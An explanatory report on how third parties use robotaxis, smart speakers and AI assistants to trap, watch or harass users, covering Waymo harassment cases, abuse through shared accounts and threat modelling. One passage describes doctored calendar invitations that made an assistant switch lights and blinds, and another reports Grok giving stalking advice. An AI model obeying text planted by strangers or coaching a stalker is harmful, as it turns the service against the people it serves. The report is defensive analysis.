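# How AI services handle harassment of their users by other people

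## Who can turn an AI service against its user

Many consumer services now sense their surroundings and act on them without a person deciding each step. Robotaxis carry passengers across cities without a driver. Smart speakers and cameras run parts of a home, and AI assistants read a user's mail and calendar and do errands based on what they find. All of these products take in signals from people other than the user. Someone who wants to frighten, follow or control the user can sometimes do so by giving the product a signal it accepts.

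People can turn an AI service against its user without hacking it, as two men did in San Francisco in September 2024. A woman who gave her name as Amina V. was riding with Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, when a man stepped in front of the car at a red light. He left, came back with a second man, and they blocked the car and demanded her phone number. According to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, the exchange lasted a few minutes, and the car stayed put even after the men had moved, until she pressed a support button. She first wrote about it on 28 September, in a post that appears in SFist's *Woman in Driverless Waymo Harassed by Bros Wanting Her Phone Number* (2024). *Incident 854* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, gives the date as 30 September, which is when she posted the video.

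Amina V. was the **user**, the person the service should be serving at that moment. The two men were **third parties**, meaning people other than the user and the company who can affect what the service does to the user. The **account owner** is the person whose login controls a device or service and who can add or remove others. On most rides the user and the account owner are the same person, but they can be different people. Waymo offered Amina V. a free ride afterwards and, according to The Washington Post's *Users of robot taxis in San Francisco targeted* (2024), she took her mother. The mother was also a user on that trip, although the free ride was her daughter's. The distinction hardly matters between the two of them, but it matters a great deal when the person with the login is the user's ex-husband, because an account owner becomes a third party as soon as somebody else is the user.

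### Strangers nearby

A stranger on the street can stop a robotaxi without a password by standing in front of it. The car's software stops for a person in its path, as it should. But a rule against hitting people does not distinguish a man who is crossing slowly from one who is blocking the car until the passenger gives him her phone number, so the car stays stopped and she is stuck.

The Washington Post spoke with Amina V. and three other riders who described harassment or threats from people outside the car. One of them, Stephanie, was going home with her sister late on a Saturday night when several young men in another car began following them and shouting. Nothing blocked the robotaxi, but it kept to its route to her house, and she did not know how to change it. Phil Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told the paper that passengers cannot order the car to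 break traffic rules.

Waymo calls such incidents "extremely rare". That may well be right, but the figure it gave KQED as support was its number of rides, about 100,000 a week in three cities, not the number of incidents. Cases have also continued, and *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, July 2026) describes another passenger who sat helpless while vandals attacked the car.

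### People who share the account

A partner, an ex or a relative usually has access already. They may have set up the speaker, they may pay the phone bill, or they may know the password because the user shared it when the relationship was good. Because the login is valid, the service wrongly treats it and every command that follows as legitimate.

Tech Times UK's *Ex-Husband Allegedly Used Amazon Alexa to Spy on Former Wife* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 the Washington Court of Appeals upheld a five-year protection order against a man who had allegedly connected to the Alexa speaker in his former wife's house. Court records describe him using Drop In, an ordinary Alexa feature that lets people talk and listen remotely through a linked device. A criminal court had already forbidden him to contact her. The judgment does not establish what he heard or how he still had access. If nobody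 had removed him from the account, the connection would have looked normal to Amazon.

This is one form of **technology-facilitated abuse**, the use of digital devices or services to monitor, control, threaten or harass someone, often a partner or former partner. The term is broad, and the figures here cover all forms of it. eSafety's *Internet of Things (IoT) and coercive control* (2026), from Australia's online safety regulator, cites a representative sample of more than 4,500 Australian adults, 51% of whom had experienced some form of it at some point. Of those who had, 37% said it happened in a current or former intimate relationship.

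Most of this abuse still runs through plain accounts and phones, and not through anything one would call AI. In a German survey published in November 2026, 175 professionals at women's shelters and counselling services looked back over four weeks of consultations. Schwarzbeck (2026), in *Die Hälfte aller gewalttätigen Partner greift auch mit Technik an*, reports that technology came up in 51% of them, while German police put the internet's part in partner violence at around 13% of cases. The anoni.net community, in *Digital abuse by partners and family members* (2026), sets out how often each method came up per 100 consultations involving technology:

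| Method | Mentions per 100 consultations |
|---|---|
| Signing in to her accounts or using her phone | 91.2 |
| Bluetooth trackers | 6.3 |
| Stalkerware (apps that secretly monitor a phone) | 2.8 |

One consultation can produce several mentions, so these figures are not percentages. Schwarzbeck puts smart-home devices at just 3.2. All of the figures are professionals' estimates. According to the survey, they are more likely to understate the problem than overstate it, partly because counsellors do not always recognise a technical method when it is described to them. Even so, the gap between the first row and the others is very large. This matters for AI products because a smart speaker or an assistant is tied to the same kind of account, and anyone who can sign in to that account can also use the assistant.

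The pattern extends beyond couples. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (Jose Such, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 domestic workers in the UK. Their employers controlled the cameras and other smart devices where they worked, and the workers had little room to negotiate over privacy. In their own homes, the same workers owned the devices and had more control.

### People who only send something

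Some third parties are neither nearby nor signed in, and can only send the user text or post it on a platform that the user is also on. An AI assistant has to read its user's messages and invitations to be useful, and it can treat a stranger's text as an instruction from the user. eSafety cites researchers who took control of smart-home devices with doctored calendar invitations, which later made lights go off and blinds open. This was a demonstration, but eSafety points out that someone could use the same method to harass a victim. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes how a model's output now feeds into planning, tool use and real operations, so a message can have physical effects.

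Platforms had a cruder version of this problem well before AI assistants. In Freed, Palmer and colleagues' *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), a study of how abusive partners use technology, 12 participants described abusers who recruited other people on social media to harass the victim. Some abusers placed fake sex advertisements with the victim's name and address. More than 25 people a night rang one woman's doorbell. A case manager said it was hard to get such advertisements taken down because the platforms replied that the ads were "legally paid for".

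These categories describe access, and the same man can move between them. Freed and colleagues found that digital harassment often starts or gets worse when an abuser loses physical access to the victim. A man who has lost the password can still send messages or wait outside. In one case from their study, an abuser tracked a woman's phone to the building where she was getting help and kicked in the front door.

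The problem is different when a person uses a chatbot to harass someone with no tie to the service, because the harasser is the user and the service is doing what its user asked. For example, the chatbot Grok reportedly gave step-by-step advice on stalking an ex, a case eSafety also mentions. This case raises the question of what a chatbot should refuse to do, rather than whom it serves.

### Why ordinary security misses this

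Security on a consumer service relies mostly on two checks. Authentication checks whether the person signing in can prove that the account is theirs, with a password, a code or a fingerprint. Authorisation checks whether that account is allowed to do what was requested. A self-driving car similarly checks whether a manoeuvre fits the rules of the road.

All of these checks can pass while someone harasses the user. An ex-husband's login is valid and his account is allowed to use Drop In. The robotaxi was right to stop for a pedestrian. The assistant had permission to read the calendar and switch the lights. An engineer would recognise a flaw only in the calendar attack, where the system treated a stranger's words as the user's.

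Designers decide what to defend against by writing a threat model, which describes the likely attackers, what they want and what they can reach. The usual attackers in these models are criminals, companies, governments and hackers. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (Levy and Schneier, 2020) cites a review of 40 academic analyses of smart-home security. Together, the analyses covered 29 kinds of attacker and 100 types of threat, but they almost entirely omitted domestic abusers. Rosanna Bellini, who studies abusive partners, makes a related point about phishing and fraud defences, which are designed to stop attackers who want money and can miss those who want control.

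Working with New York City's domestic violence office, Freed and colleagues ran 11 focus groups with 39 survivors and interviewed 50 professionals such as case workers, lawyers and police officers. Most of the attacks that people described took no advanced skill. What participants called "hacking" was usually the abuser guessing a password or knowing the answer to a security question. Freed and colleagues call the missing attacker a **UI-bound adversary** (UI stands for user interface), an abuser who needs no technical skill because the product's ordinary screens and controls are enough. He signs in, or makes the victim sign in, and then has the same privileges as she does. Because he doesn't try to gain deeper access to the system, there is no intrusion for a security team to detect.

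Strictly, the term fits only people with a login. It doesn't cover the man in the road, who never touched a screen, and whoever writes a doctored invitation may need some skill. The study is also limited because all of the survivors were women, most had already left, and the relationships were mostly heterosexual. It offers little evidence either way on how common spyware was. Fifteen participants suspected that an abuser had installed some and only three cases were confirmed, but none of the participants had used a tool that could have found it. The German survey, eight years later and in another country, also found account access to be far more common than stalkerware, which makes the basic finding easier to believe.

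Levy and Schneier extend the discussion from violent partners to families, friends and carers, and call all of these "intimate threats". (Levy also co-wrote the 2018 study, so the two papers are not independent.) People who live together can pick up each other's phones, which defeats many security measures. A code sent to a phone is little help if the attacker can read the lock screen, and one woman opened her husband's phone by putting his sleeping hand on the fingerprint reader. Intimates also know the answers to security questions, such as the name of a first pet. They often have power over the other person through money, age or the law.

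Their motives are also hard to plan for, because some are kind. A parent who tracks a child, or a daughter who puts a camera in her elderly mother's room, may be doing what a good relative should do. And people who act out of love or jealousy do not weigh risk and effort against reward as a thief would. Schneier recalls working through the combinations of a four-digit padlock at home as a child. There were ten thousand possibilities, which might have stopped a burglar, but he was bored and had all day to try them.

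Freed and colleagues think it is worth trying to build services that can tell an abuser from a victim. A company might look for the ways abusers behave once they are signed in, and flag those sessions. Levy and Schneier are less hopeful about at least one case, since a remote website will very likely be unable to tell when someone logs in under threat of violence. Both may be right, because an ex who reads a woman's messages from another city leaves a pattern that software might detect, while there is much less to detect when she types her own password with her abuser standing behind her.

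Even perfect detection would not settle who should control a service. Companies have a commercial reason to design for the paying customer, but Levy and Schneier stress that the purchaser of a product is not its only user. The law sometimes makes the problem worse. When a nursing-home resident can no longer consent to a camera in her room, the decision usually passes to a representative, who is most often the relative who wants the camera. Telephone companies have a similar problem with much simpler technology. One survivor told Freed and colleagues that her husband had bought her phone and put it in his name. When she called the phone company to change this, it refused because the account was in his name.

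## How a pedestrian can hold a robotaxi and its passenger in place

A robotaxi passenger usually holds the account, has paid the fare and has picked the destination, but can't make the car move while someone is standing in front of it. There are good reasons to write the software this way, though it has left passengers with no safe way to leave during attacks that lasted six and ten minutes.

### Why the car stays put

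A self-driving car uses cameras, radar and lidar (sensors that measure distance with laser light) to locate the people and objects around it. Its software predicts where each may go next and looks for a path that keeps clear of them all. If there is no such path, the car stops and waits until one opens up.

Companies have legal as well as moral reasons to build cars this way. The Maclean's article *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians* points out that Volvo and Google, whose self-driving project became Waymo, promised to accept liability for any collision involving their cars. To keep that promise, they have to avoid all contact with pedestrians and cyclists.

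The software could in principle make an exception for attackers, but it would have to distinguish them from everyone else who walks up to a car, including drunks, lost tourists and people who need help. If it mistakes an attacker for a harmless person, the passenger is stuck and frightened, and perhaps in danger if the attacker gets a door open. The opposite mistake is much worse, because the software then drives a heavy vehicle at a harmless person. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told The Washington Post that these vehicles "are way behind when it comes to interpreting human behavior". As long as that is true, an exception for attackers would probably injure innocent people.

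A human driver in the same spot has more choices, such as reversing, running the red light, mounting the kerb, or creeping forward until the man steps aside. Some of these are illegal, and creeping forward works only because he can't be sure the driver will stop. In Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo*, Carnegie Mellon engineer Phil Koopman says that human drivers "are the captain of the ship", and that a computer that can only navigate traffic doesn't fill that role. The passenger can't fill it either, because Waymo's software does not let a rider climb into the driver's seat and take over, according to The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack*, a reprint of a 2026 New York Times article. In one attack, the company's staff also declined to direct the car away while somebody was standing near it.

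### A game of chicken

Adam Millard-Ball, then at the University of California, Santa Cruz, anticipated much of this before robotaxis were common. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018, first published online in October 2016), he used game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what someone else will do, to study who gives way at a crosswalk.

Millard-Ball started from chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Pedestrians play a version of it whenever they cross without a traffic signal. A pedestrian who steps out saves time if the car stops and may die if it doesn't. Most drivers don't want to hit anyone, but a few are drunk or looking at a phone, and the pedestrian has far more to lose. So pedestrians usually wait, even where they have the right of way. When Millard-Ball replaced the human driver with a self-driving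 car, he got the opposite result. As he explained in UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change*, pedestrians know that the car has no drunk or distracted driver and will follow the law, so they step out and the car stops.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a pedestrian gains 1 point if he makes a car stop, loses 10,000 points if it hits him, and gets 0 if he stays on the pavement.

| Who is driving | Chance of being hit | Expected loss | Payoff from stepping out |
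|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 − 10 = −9 |
| Software | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 |

A pedestrian is better off waiting for a human driver but stepping in front of a robotaxi, because stepping out is worth the risk only when the chance of being hit is below 1 in 10,000. He is equally brave and values his life just as much in both cases, but he can trust the robotaxi more to stop.

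Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, writes that a good way to win a game of chicken is to behave like a sociopath who would rather die than swerve. A company can't sell a car that behaves like that, but pedestrians gain a reason to be unpredictable, since a sudden step into the street is enough to slow the car.

Millard-Ball's crosswalk game models a pedestrian who wants to cross the road, and leaves out the worse problem of a harasser who wants to keep the car stopped. The harasser gains more with every minute he stays, while his risk of injury stays near zero because the car is standing still. With a human driver his risk would rise, since she might panic or lose her temper and accelerate. The main deterrent left is punishment. If blocking a car for five minutes is worth 5 points to him and he would lose 500 points from a fine, blocking stops being worthwhile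 only when he expects at least a 1 in 100 chance of being caught and fined.

For the argument to hold, Millard-Ball says, the car must have enough distance to brake. Many of the cases below meet this condition because they began at a traffic light, where the car had already stopped. Pedestrians must also be able to tell which cars drive themselves, a point that The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* takes from his paper. That was a real limit in 2016, but it is hardly one now in San Francisco, where people know what a Waymo looks like.

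A bigger weakness of the model is that some attackers aren't calculating. A man screaming at a car in a rage probably hasn't worked out his odds. But the model still shows that the scene lacks the fear of being run over, which would make even an angry man think about stepping back.

Millard-Ball mostly expected passengers to face delays. In UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, he compares the ride to driving down a street "filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children". He thought cities could respond by fencing off pavements and punishing jaywalkers, or by giving pedestrians more streets. He said he had wanted to test his theory by stepping in front of a self-driving car, but always noticed them a bit too late.

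### A driver dressed as a car seat

*Defense Against the Dark Cars* (Moore, Currano et al., 2020) describes what people on real streets did to a car made to look driverless. The team fitted an ordinary car with fake lidar and stickers reading "Driverless Vehicle". A driver hidden under a costume that looked like a car seat stayed in control throughout. Researchers call this a Wizard-of-Oz study, because a hidden person does what the machine appears to be doing. Video recordings and interviews with pedestrians who agreed to talk showed that most of them believed the car had no driver.

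Five studies of this kind, conducted over four years in three countries, recorded ten instances of people deliberately obstructing or bothering the car, ranging from playful to aggressive. Moore and colleagues called it "griefing", a word from online gaming for harassment that "utilizes aspects of the game structure or physics in unintended ways". The word fits because a person who blocks a robotaxi is using a rule of the road for an unintended purpose. Moore and colleagues preferred it to "bullying" because not all of the behaviour was violent or meant to demean, but they still thought that anything that delays a trip could be a problem for developers and customers.

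Ten instances cannot show whether people obstruct driverless cars more often than ordinary ones, or by how much. The studies also covered interference with the car, not threats to a person inside. They do establish that people were interfering with driverless cars in more than one country before large robotaxi fleets existed. Moore and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how long the behaviour would take to subside naturally, and six years later it has not subsided. They also proposed some design principles to counter it, which they called speculative.

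### The record since 2024

Robert Moreno and his husband were a couple of minutes into a Waymo ride in San Francisco when a person tried to cover the car's sensors just as the light turned green. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 853* dates this to 3 February 2024. It was night and pouring with rain, and the couple did not know whether getting out would be safer than staying. Moreno tapped the support button and staff talked to them. The person walked away some minutes later. *SF couple describes feeling 'trapped' riding in Waymo driverless car* (Pena, 2024) quotes Scott Moura of UC Berkeley, who explained that blocking the sensors is like blindfolding a driver. So the car had a second reason to stay still, besides the person next to it. Waymo told Moreno afterwards that riders should stay inside unless they urgently need to get out.

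Some other riders did get out that year. Gazetteer SF describes a video in which men jumped on and off a stopped Waymo. The bystander who filmed it said the women riding in the car had stepped out and were then locked out. Another video, posted on 24 September 2024, shows a man and his dog sitting inside a Waymo while people draw on the outside with paint pens.

The men who demanded Amina V.'s phone number stopped her car a few days later. She told KQED that during those few minutes the car's screen showed a message that help would come shortly. After the men left, she pressed the support button, and staff told her they had seen what was happening through the car's cameras.

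In October 2024 a rider named Elliot was waiting at a red light late at night when a man tried the door and knocked on the window. Elliot shouted at him to go away. The man briefly waved what looked like a knife, shrugged and left. It ended too quickly for Elliot to call anyone, but he filmed it and went to the police a few days later. The man didn't need to block the car because it was already stopped at the red light, which a frightened human driver might have run.

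The following month, young men in another car chased a robotaxi carrying Stephanie and her sister. The robotaxi never stopped, so the yielding rule was not a factor. Stephanie rang 911 and later told The Washington Post that the dispatcher had said police could not send a car to a moving vehicle. The men gave up about a minute from her house. Waymo confirmed the incident. Stephanie had not been able to read the men's number plate, and the company later refused to give her the video that might have shown it.

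In May 2025, five men on e-bikes surrounded a Waymo in Los Angeles and forced it to stop. They banged on the windows and demanded that the passenger, technology writer and speaker Anders Sorman-Nilsson, open up. He said the car sat there for around five minutes, until the men lost interest and rode off.

The best-documented long attack took place in San Francisco in January 2026. Doug Fulop was going home with two other passengers when a man crossed in front of the car, doubled back and began screaming. He punched the windows, tried to lift the car, and said he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. Fulop thought running was too dangerous because the man was trying the locked doors. The passengers called 911 and Waymo's support line, whose staff stayed on the phone. After about six minutes, bystanders began cheering the attacker on, which distracted him, and he moved far enough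 away for the car to drive off. Police arrived soon afterwards, and a police report supports Fulop's account, according to The Star.

Late at night on 9 May 2026 (the date given in the AI Incident Database), two vandals attacked Sherman Watson's robotaxi after it stopped at a light in San Francisco's Marina District. The attack lasted about ten minutes, according to Barmann's summary of Watson's interview with the San Francisco Chronicle. Watson was in the front passenger seat when the windscreen shattered, and he thought his life was in danger. He couldn't sound the horn or get support to move the car.

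In the six named cases before Watson's, the episode ended because the attackers left, gave up or got distracted. Support staff talked to some of the passengers and helped Amina V.'s car to start again, but they did not end any of the six confrontations. This roughly fits the game of chicken, since the person outside had little reason to stop before he was bored. The cases also show that the yielding rule is not the only problem. A car that was bolder around pedestrians might have helped Fulop, but it would not have helped the two sisters, who needed a different route.

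### Other operators and cities

All seven of those passengers were riding with Waymo in California, but people have tested other companies' cars too. In *Tesla Cybercab Challenged by Idiot*, Herger (2026) describes someone testing Tesla's robotaxi in September 2026 and recalls that Kyle Vogt, the founder of the robotaxi company Cruise, already had a series of videos of people jumping in front of its cars. Carscoops warned readers about the same Tesla episode in *PSA* (2026). Neither article describes anyone threatening a passenger. But cyclists in Golden Gate Park did hold up a Waymo carrying a Washington Post reporter on a test ride, laughing as they wove in front of it.

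In the latest case, a man in Denver has repeatedly boxed in Waymo's cars and thrown eggs at them since the company began offering rides there in September 2026. Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026) quotes a news report that says Waymo has counted at least 30 episodes. Police had not identified him, although they had photos, video and the make of his car, which belonged to a fleet that rents to Lyft drivers. The accounts do not mention riders, so they are evidence of how easily one person can repeatedly stop a robotaxi, but not of passengers being harassed.

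It is also evidence about punishment, which the earlier example left as the main possible deterrent to blockers. Denver's prosecutors declined to bring charges. In *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, Stumpf quotes their spokesperson as saying, "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed." Waymo disagrees, having taken cars off the road and paid about $2,000 for cleaning, and officials are still looking into it. San Francisco prosecutors did charge a man with felony vandalism in 2025, after four documented incidents. Watson's attackers smashed a windscreen in front of him, and police filed the case as "malicious mischief". These are only three cases, but in each the authorities focused on what happened to the car. If that is typical, someone who frightens a passenger without damaging the car runs very little risk of punishment.

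### Would a driver have been better?

Several of these passengers wished someone had been at the wheel. Elliot wanted a driver who would have "slammed on the gas". Fulop, who stopped using Waymo for a while, told The New York Times that passengers "deserve more safety". He said he would avoid Waymo at night unless the company changed its policy of not intervening when someone threatens riders.

Sorman-Nilsson drew the opposite conclusion from a similar experience. He felt safe behind locked doors with cameras recording the men outside. He thought a human driver might have panicked and made things worse, or made him hand over his wallet. Amina V. felt "like a sitting duck" but still judged Waymo safer than ride-hailing, where drivers had watched YouTube at the wheel or otherwise made her uncomfortable. Another rider, Madelline, got stuck at around 2 a.m. when two drivers in a road-rage dispute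 blocked the intersection. She would like more control over the route, but she prefers being alone in a car to riding with some of her past Uber and Lyft drivers.

These people mostly agree on the facts. Removing the driver means the passenger can't be harassed by one, but it also leaves nobody who could drive her away from strangers outside. Stephanie had chosen Waymo to avoid being alone with a driver she didn't know. After the chase, she said she would still ride by day but might be safer at night with somebody else in the car.

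Whether passengers face more danger from outsiders in a robotaxi or from the driver in an ordinary taxi or ride-hailing car depends on how often each kind of threat occurs and how badly it ends. Gazetteer SF looked into this in late 2024 and found no report of anyone violently assaulting or robbing a robotaxi passenger, which counts in favour of locked doors. But Fulop believed that his attacker would have broken through if he had kept hitting the same window, and Watson's windscreen broke. The comparison also has to count harm to people outside the car, because a driver who flees by accelerating towards a man in the road may save her passenger but kill the man.

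### How rare is "extremely rare"?

Waymo still used nearly the same words in 2026, when a spokesperson called Fulop's attack a "rare occurrence". The company provided 15 million passenger trips in 2025, three times as many as the year before. With that many trips, "extremely rare" could describe very different numbers of incidents. The figures below are again hypothetical, apart from the 15 million.

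| If it happens once in every | Cases in 2025 | Yearly chance for someone who rides twice a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 trips | 1,500, or about four a day | about 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 trips | 150, or about three a week | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 trips | 15 | about 1 in 10,000 |

Most people would accept "extremely rare" as a description of the risk on any one trip in all three rows, but a city council would react very differently to four cases a day than to fifteen a year. If the rate per trip stays the same, tripling the trips triples the number of frightened people. Koopman calls this a scaling issue, meaning that a problem nobody notices with 100 robotaxis becomes hard to ignore with 10,000.

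Dividing published cases by trips does not give a reliable estimate of the rate. At least six of the passenger cases above date from 2024, when Waymo gave about 5 million rides, and only one dates from 2025, when it gave 15 million. By that measure, riding became about eighteen times safer in a year. More likely, reporters went looking for similar stories after Amina V.'s video went viral in the autumn of 2024. The AI Incident Database shows the same effect, with eight news reports about Amina V. and one about Moreno, though both were stuck for only minutes. The database relies on press coverage, as does the OECD's incident monitor, which collects its cases from news sources automatically.

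Some incidents are also never reported to the company or the police, which makes journalists less likely to hear of them. Elliot had no time to call support during the encounter, and Madelline called her sister and didn't think to call Waymo. Stephanie's chase, which the company confirmed, was not public until she spoke to The Washington Post. In Denver, Waymo counted at least 30 episodes, its investigator reported seven to the police, and prosecutors have charged nobody. A count of the Denver incidents based on police reports would have missed about three quarters of them, and court records would have shown none.

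The published cases are a minimum count. They show that people have held passengers in place for five, six and about ten minutes, and that this was still happening in 2026. They don't show how likely this is to happen to a rider, or that Waymo is wrong, since they are consistent with even the lowest row of the table.

Waymo is much better placed to work out the real figure. It has the camera footage and the support calls, and in Denver it counted one man's eggings. It gives a rate for crashes and claims 90% fewer that cause serious injury or worse than human drivers have over the same distance. It has not given reporters a harassment rate.

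## What a robotaxi company can do for a threatened passenger

Waymo's staff can usually talk to a threatened passenger within a minute or so, watch the scene through the car's cameras and call the police. They can do much less to get her away from the person threatening her, because they don't drive the car, and the software that does won't move it while someone is in the way.

Waymo describes these arrangements in its **Passenger Safety Plan**, the document in which a driverless taxi company tells California's regulator how it protects passengers. The January 2026 version is part of Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a request to run the service in more of the state. The plan is good evidence of what Waymo has built and how it trains its staff, but weaker evidence of how well these measures work during an attack, because Waymo wrote it to win approval.

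### From the first tap to the police

The screen inside a Waymo has buttons to lock the doors, pull over and call **Rider Support**, company staff who can request help or change a stop. Anyone in the car can press the support button, including a guest of the account owner. The account owner can also use the app to phone or message support, or to dial 911.

According to Waymo, staff typically answer calls and chats within 60 seconds, though some callers may wait longer. The agent can see live information about the trip. Waymo may use the cameras inside the car to help in an emergency, and staff can check the street through the outside cameras. In 2024, they had already done so by the time Amina V. reached them.

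The 2026 plan adds an on-screen prompt that lets a passenger mark her need for help as urgent. Waymo writes that riders "may be prompted" to use it in an unsafe situation, so it may not always be on the screen. The software also alerts staff automatically when it detects a possible collision or another interruption to the trip. It is less clear whether a man standing in front of the car counts as an interruption, at least for the first minute, since cars routinely stop for pedestrians.

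Waymo makes a firmer commitment to call the police about riders than about hostile people outside the car. The plan's section on assaults and harassment covers behavior by people using the service. If staff see a rider doing something that may be criminal, they will end the trip, have the car pull over somewhere safe and call 911. For hostile people outside the car, Waymo says only that its teams can request the police "as may be needed", though in practice staff may well call just as quickly.

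Attacks in the published cases lasted five, six and ten minutes, so if the company had answered within a minute, most of those passengers could have had someone to talk to for nearly the whole time. A quick answer would not have helped Elliot, who had no time to call. Doug Fulop did call, but the police did not arrive until the attack was over.

The "Pull over" button ends the trip early at the next safe spot, so it is a poor choice when another car is chasing the passenger's. "Pull ahead" is more useful. If she reaches her stop and is wary of someone on the pavement, she can use it to send the car on to the next place where it is allowed to stop. She can also pick a new destination at any point, even after arriving.

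| Situation | What the passenger can do | What she still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Someone blocks the car | Stay behind locked doors, call support or 911, sound the horn if the screen offers it | Anyone who can move the car |
| Another car follows hers | Change the destination, call 911 | A quick way to find a safe place to go |
| Someone is waiting at her stop | Pull ahead or change the destination before getting out | A warning, if she hasn't noticed him |

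If a trip can't continue, staff can order the passenger another Waymo. This helps after a breakdown, but after an attack she would have to get out and wait for the next car, possibly with the attacker still there.

### Advising a car and driving it

**Remote assistance** means that staff elsewhere advise a self-driving car when it is unsure, usually without steering it. For example, if the software can't tell whether a stationary lorry in its lane is parked or waiting in traffic, the car sends a question and its camera pictures. Someone answers that the lorry is parked, and the software plans its own way round. Waymo says this help usually takes seconds. Staff can also help a car find a way around an obstruction or turn round in several moves.

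In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers, brakes and accelerates the car over a data connection. The video takes time to reach that person, and the commands take more time to reach the car. At 25 miles per hour a car covers about 11 metres a second, so with a total delay of half a second (an illustrative figure) it would travel more than five metres before it responded. Even at walking pace it would roll well over half a metre, which is a lot if someone is leaning on the bonnet.

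Waymo allows a small amount of remote driving. In a footnote to the plan, the company says that its Event Response team, which handles disruptive incidents, can reposition a car remotely "in very limited circumstances", such as moving it from a freeway lane to the shoulder, and only at very low speed over a very short distance. So the company can move at least some stopped cars remotely, and its refusal to do so for a threatened passenger is partly a matter of policy. But a man on foot could easily keep up with a car moving that slowly, so this tool would not have saved anyone in the published cases.

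Waymo has described two other limits. In 2024 it said that support staff could not set a specific route for a car, a technical limit that a software update could remove. In January 2026 its staff would not direct Fulop's car away while his attacker stood nearby. That was a judgment about risk, so better tools alone would not change it.

Because of these limits, getting away depends on three parties. The passenger can choose where to go, staff can advise, and the software controls whether the car moves. A taxi driver does all three herself and can quickly change her mind.

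### What Waymo tells the regulator about hostile people

Part VI of Waymo's plan, "Responding to Adverse Events", has a section on unsafe scenarios outside the car. The section covers "hostile individuals" along with sudden road closures and natural disasters, and vandalism is its only example of what hostile individuals do. It then describes three kinds of protection.

Waymo's first protection is to keep its cars away from likely trouble. It can redirect the fleet around a closed road or send fewer cars near a parade. This probably prevents some attacks by crowds, which tend to gather in places the company can learn about, but it doesn't protect a passenger from a lone man who walks up to the car at a red light.

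If a car runs into trouble, Waymo relies on its driving software. The software can recognise an emergency scene from a distance and turn the car round while there is still room, and it can detect crowds in the road and avoid hitting anyone. Neither ability helps much when the car has already stopped and the attacker is within reach, which is how most of the publicly reported attacks began.

At that point, the company's remaining options mostly involve sound. Staff can play recorded messages through speakers on the outside of the car. Some are polite, such as a request to step back because the car needs more space to move. Another tells people to stop because the authorities are on their way. The car can play certain messages on its own, and it can honk. The warning about the authorities is the most promising because arrest is the main thing people blocking the car still have to fear, but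 it will lose its effect if they learn that the police rarely come in time.

The third protection is preparing first responders. Waymo runs exercises and says it has trained more than 11,500 first responders in California. A code on the car's window connects them to a company hotline, and staff can also speak to them through the car's speakers. If necessary, staff can let the police switch the car to manual mode and drive it away. These measures do little for the passenger until an officer reaches the car.

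Waymo does not say in Part VI when, if ever, staff would move a car away from an attacker, or how long a passenger should expect to wait. If someone interferes with the sensors, support gets an alert and the car stays where it is until it is safe to proceed, much as happened to Robert Moreno in 2024.

A passenger in an Amazon Zoox may have fewer options than one in a Waymo. Zoox vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A police officer therefore couldn't drive a stranded Zoox away as she could a Waymo, though an attacker who got inside couldn't grab the wheel either.

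### Could the car do more?

A robotaxi already has cameras, and if it could recognise threats by itself, it could call for help before a frightened passenger found the right button. But real threats are rare, and people who merely look threatening are common. Waymo was giving more than 450,000 rides a week in early 2026. Suppose, using invented rates, that one ride in 100,000 involves a real threat, that the software catches 90% of those, and that it raises a false alarm on one ordinary ride in 1,000. In 450,000 rides, it would catch about four real threats and raise about 450 false alarms.

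| | Rides a week | Alarms a week |
|---|---|---|
| Real threat | 4.5 | about 4 |
| No threat | about 449,995 | about 450 |

Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. That is acceptable if an alarm only makes a member of staff check the cameras, since 450 alarms a week is about 64 a day for the whole fleet. It would be dangerous if an alarm made the car push its way out. The cars would do this around harmless people about 23,000 times a year, and if one in 1,000 of those moves hurt somebody, about 23 people would be injured each year. The benefit would go to about 210 passengers a year, many of whom would probably have got home unhurt anyway.

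The result depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If the software made a hundred times fewer false alarms, real and false alarms would be about equally common, and an escape rule would be easier to defend. Asking the passenger whether she is in danger could also help. If people in no danger wrongly said yes once in every 100 false alarms, only four or five false alarms a week would get through. So the best use of automatic detection, at least for now, is to alert staff and ask the passenger, without moving the car.

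A gentler rule would let the car reverse or turn round, but only into space that its sensors show to be empty. The car still couldn't touch anyone, but it could make manoeuvres that a robotaxi would normally avoid. This might have worked for Amina V. in the first few seconds, when only one man was in front of her car. It would not have helped in Los Angeles, where five men on e-bikes surrounded the car. At a red light, there is often another vehicle behind, which would prevent the car from reversing.

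Even this gentler rule could lead to injuries. A child can run into a space that was empty a second ago, and a driver behind does not expect the car in front to back up. An attacker may be holding on to the car, as Fulop's attacker was when he tried to lift it, and could fall under a wheel when it moves. He would bear much of the blame, but most people don't think shouting at a taxi justifies being run over. Someone who had come to help the passenger could also fall under the car.

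Any rule that makes the car drive away from a threat also gives strangers another way to control it. If certain behaviour made cars drive away, people would soon learn that, and some would do it for fun. A company can reduce this by having staff confirm each case, but this takes time.

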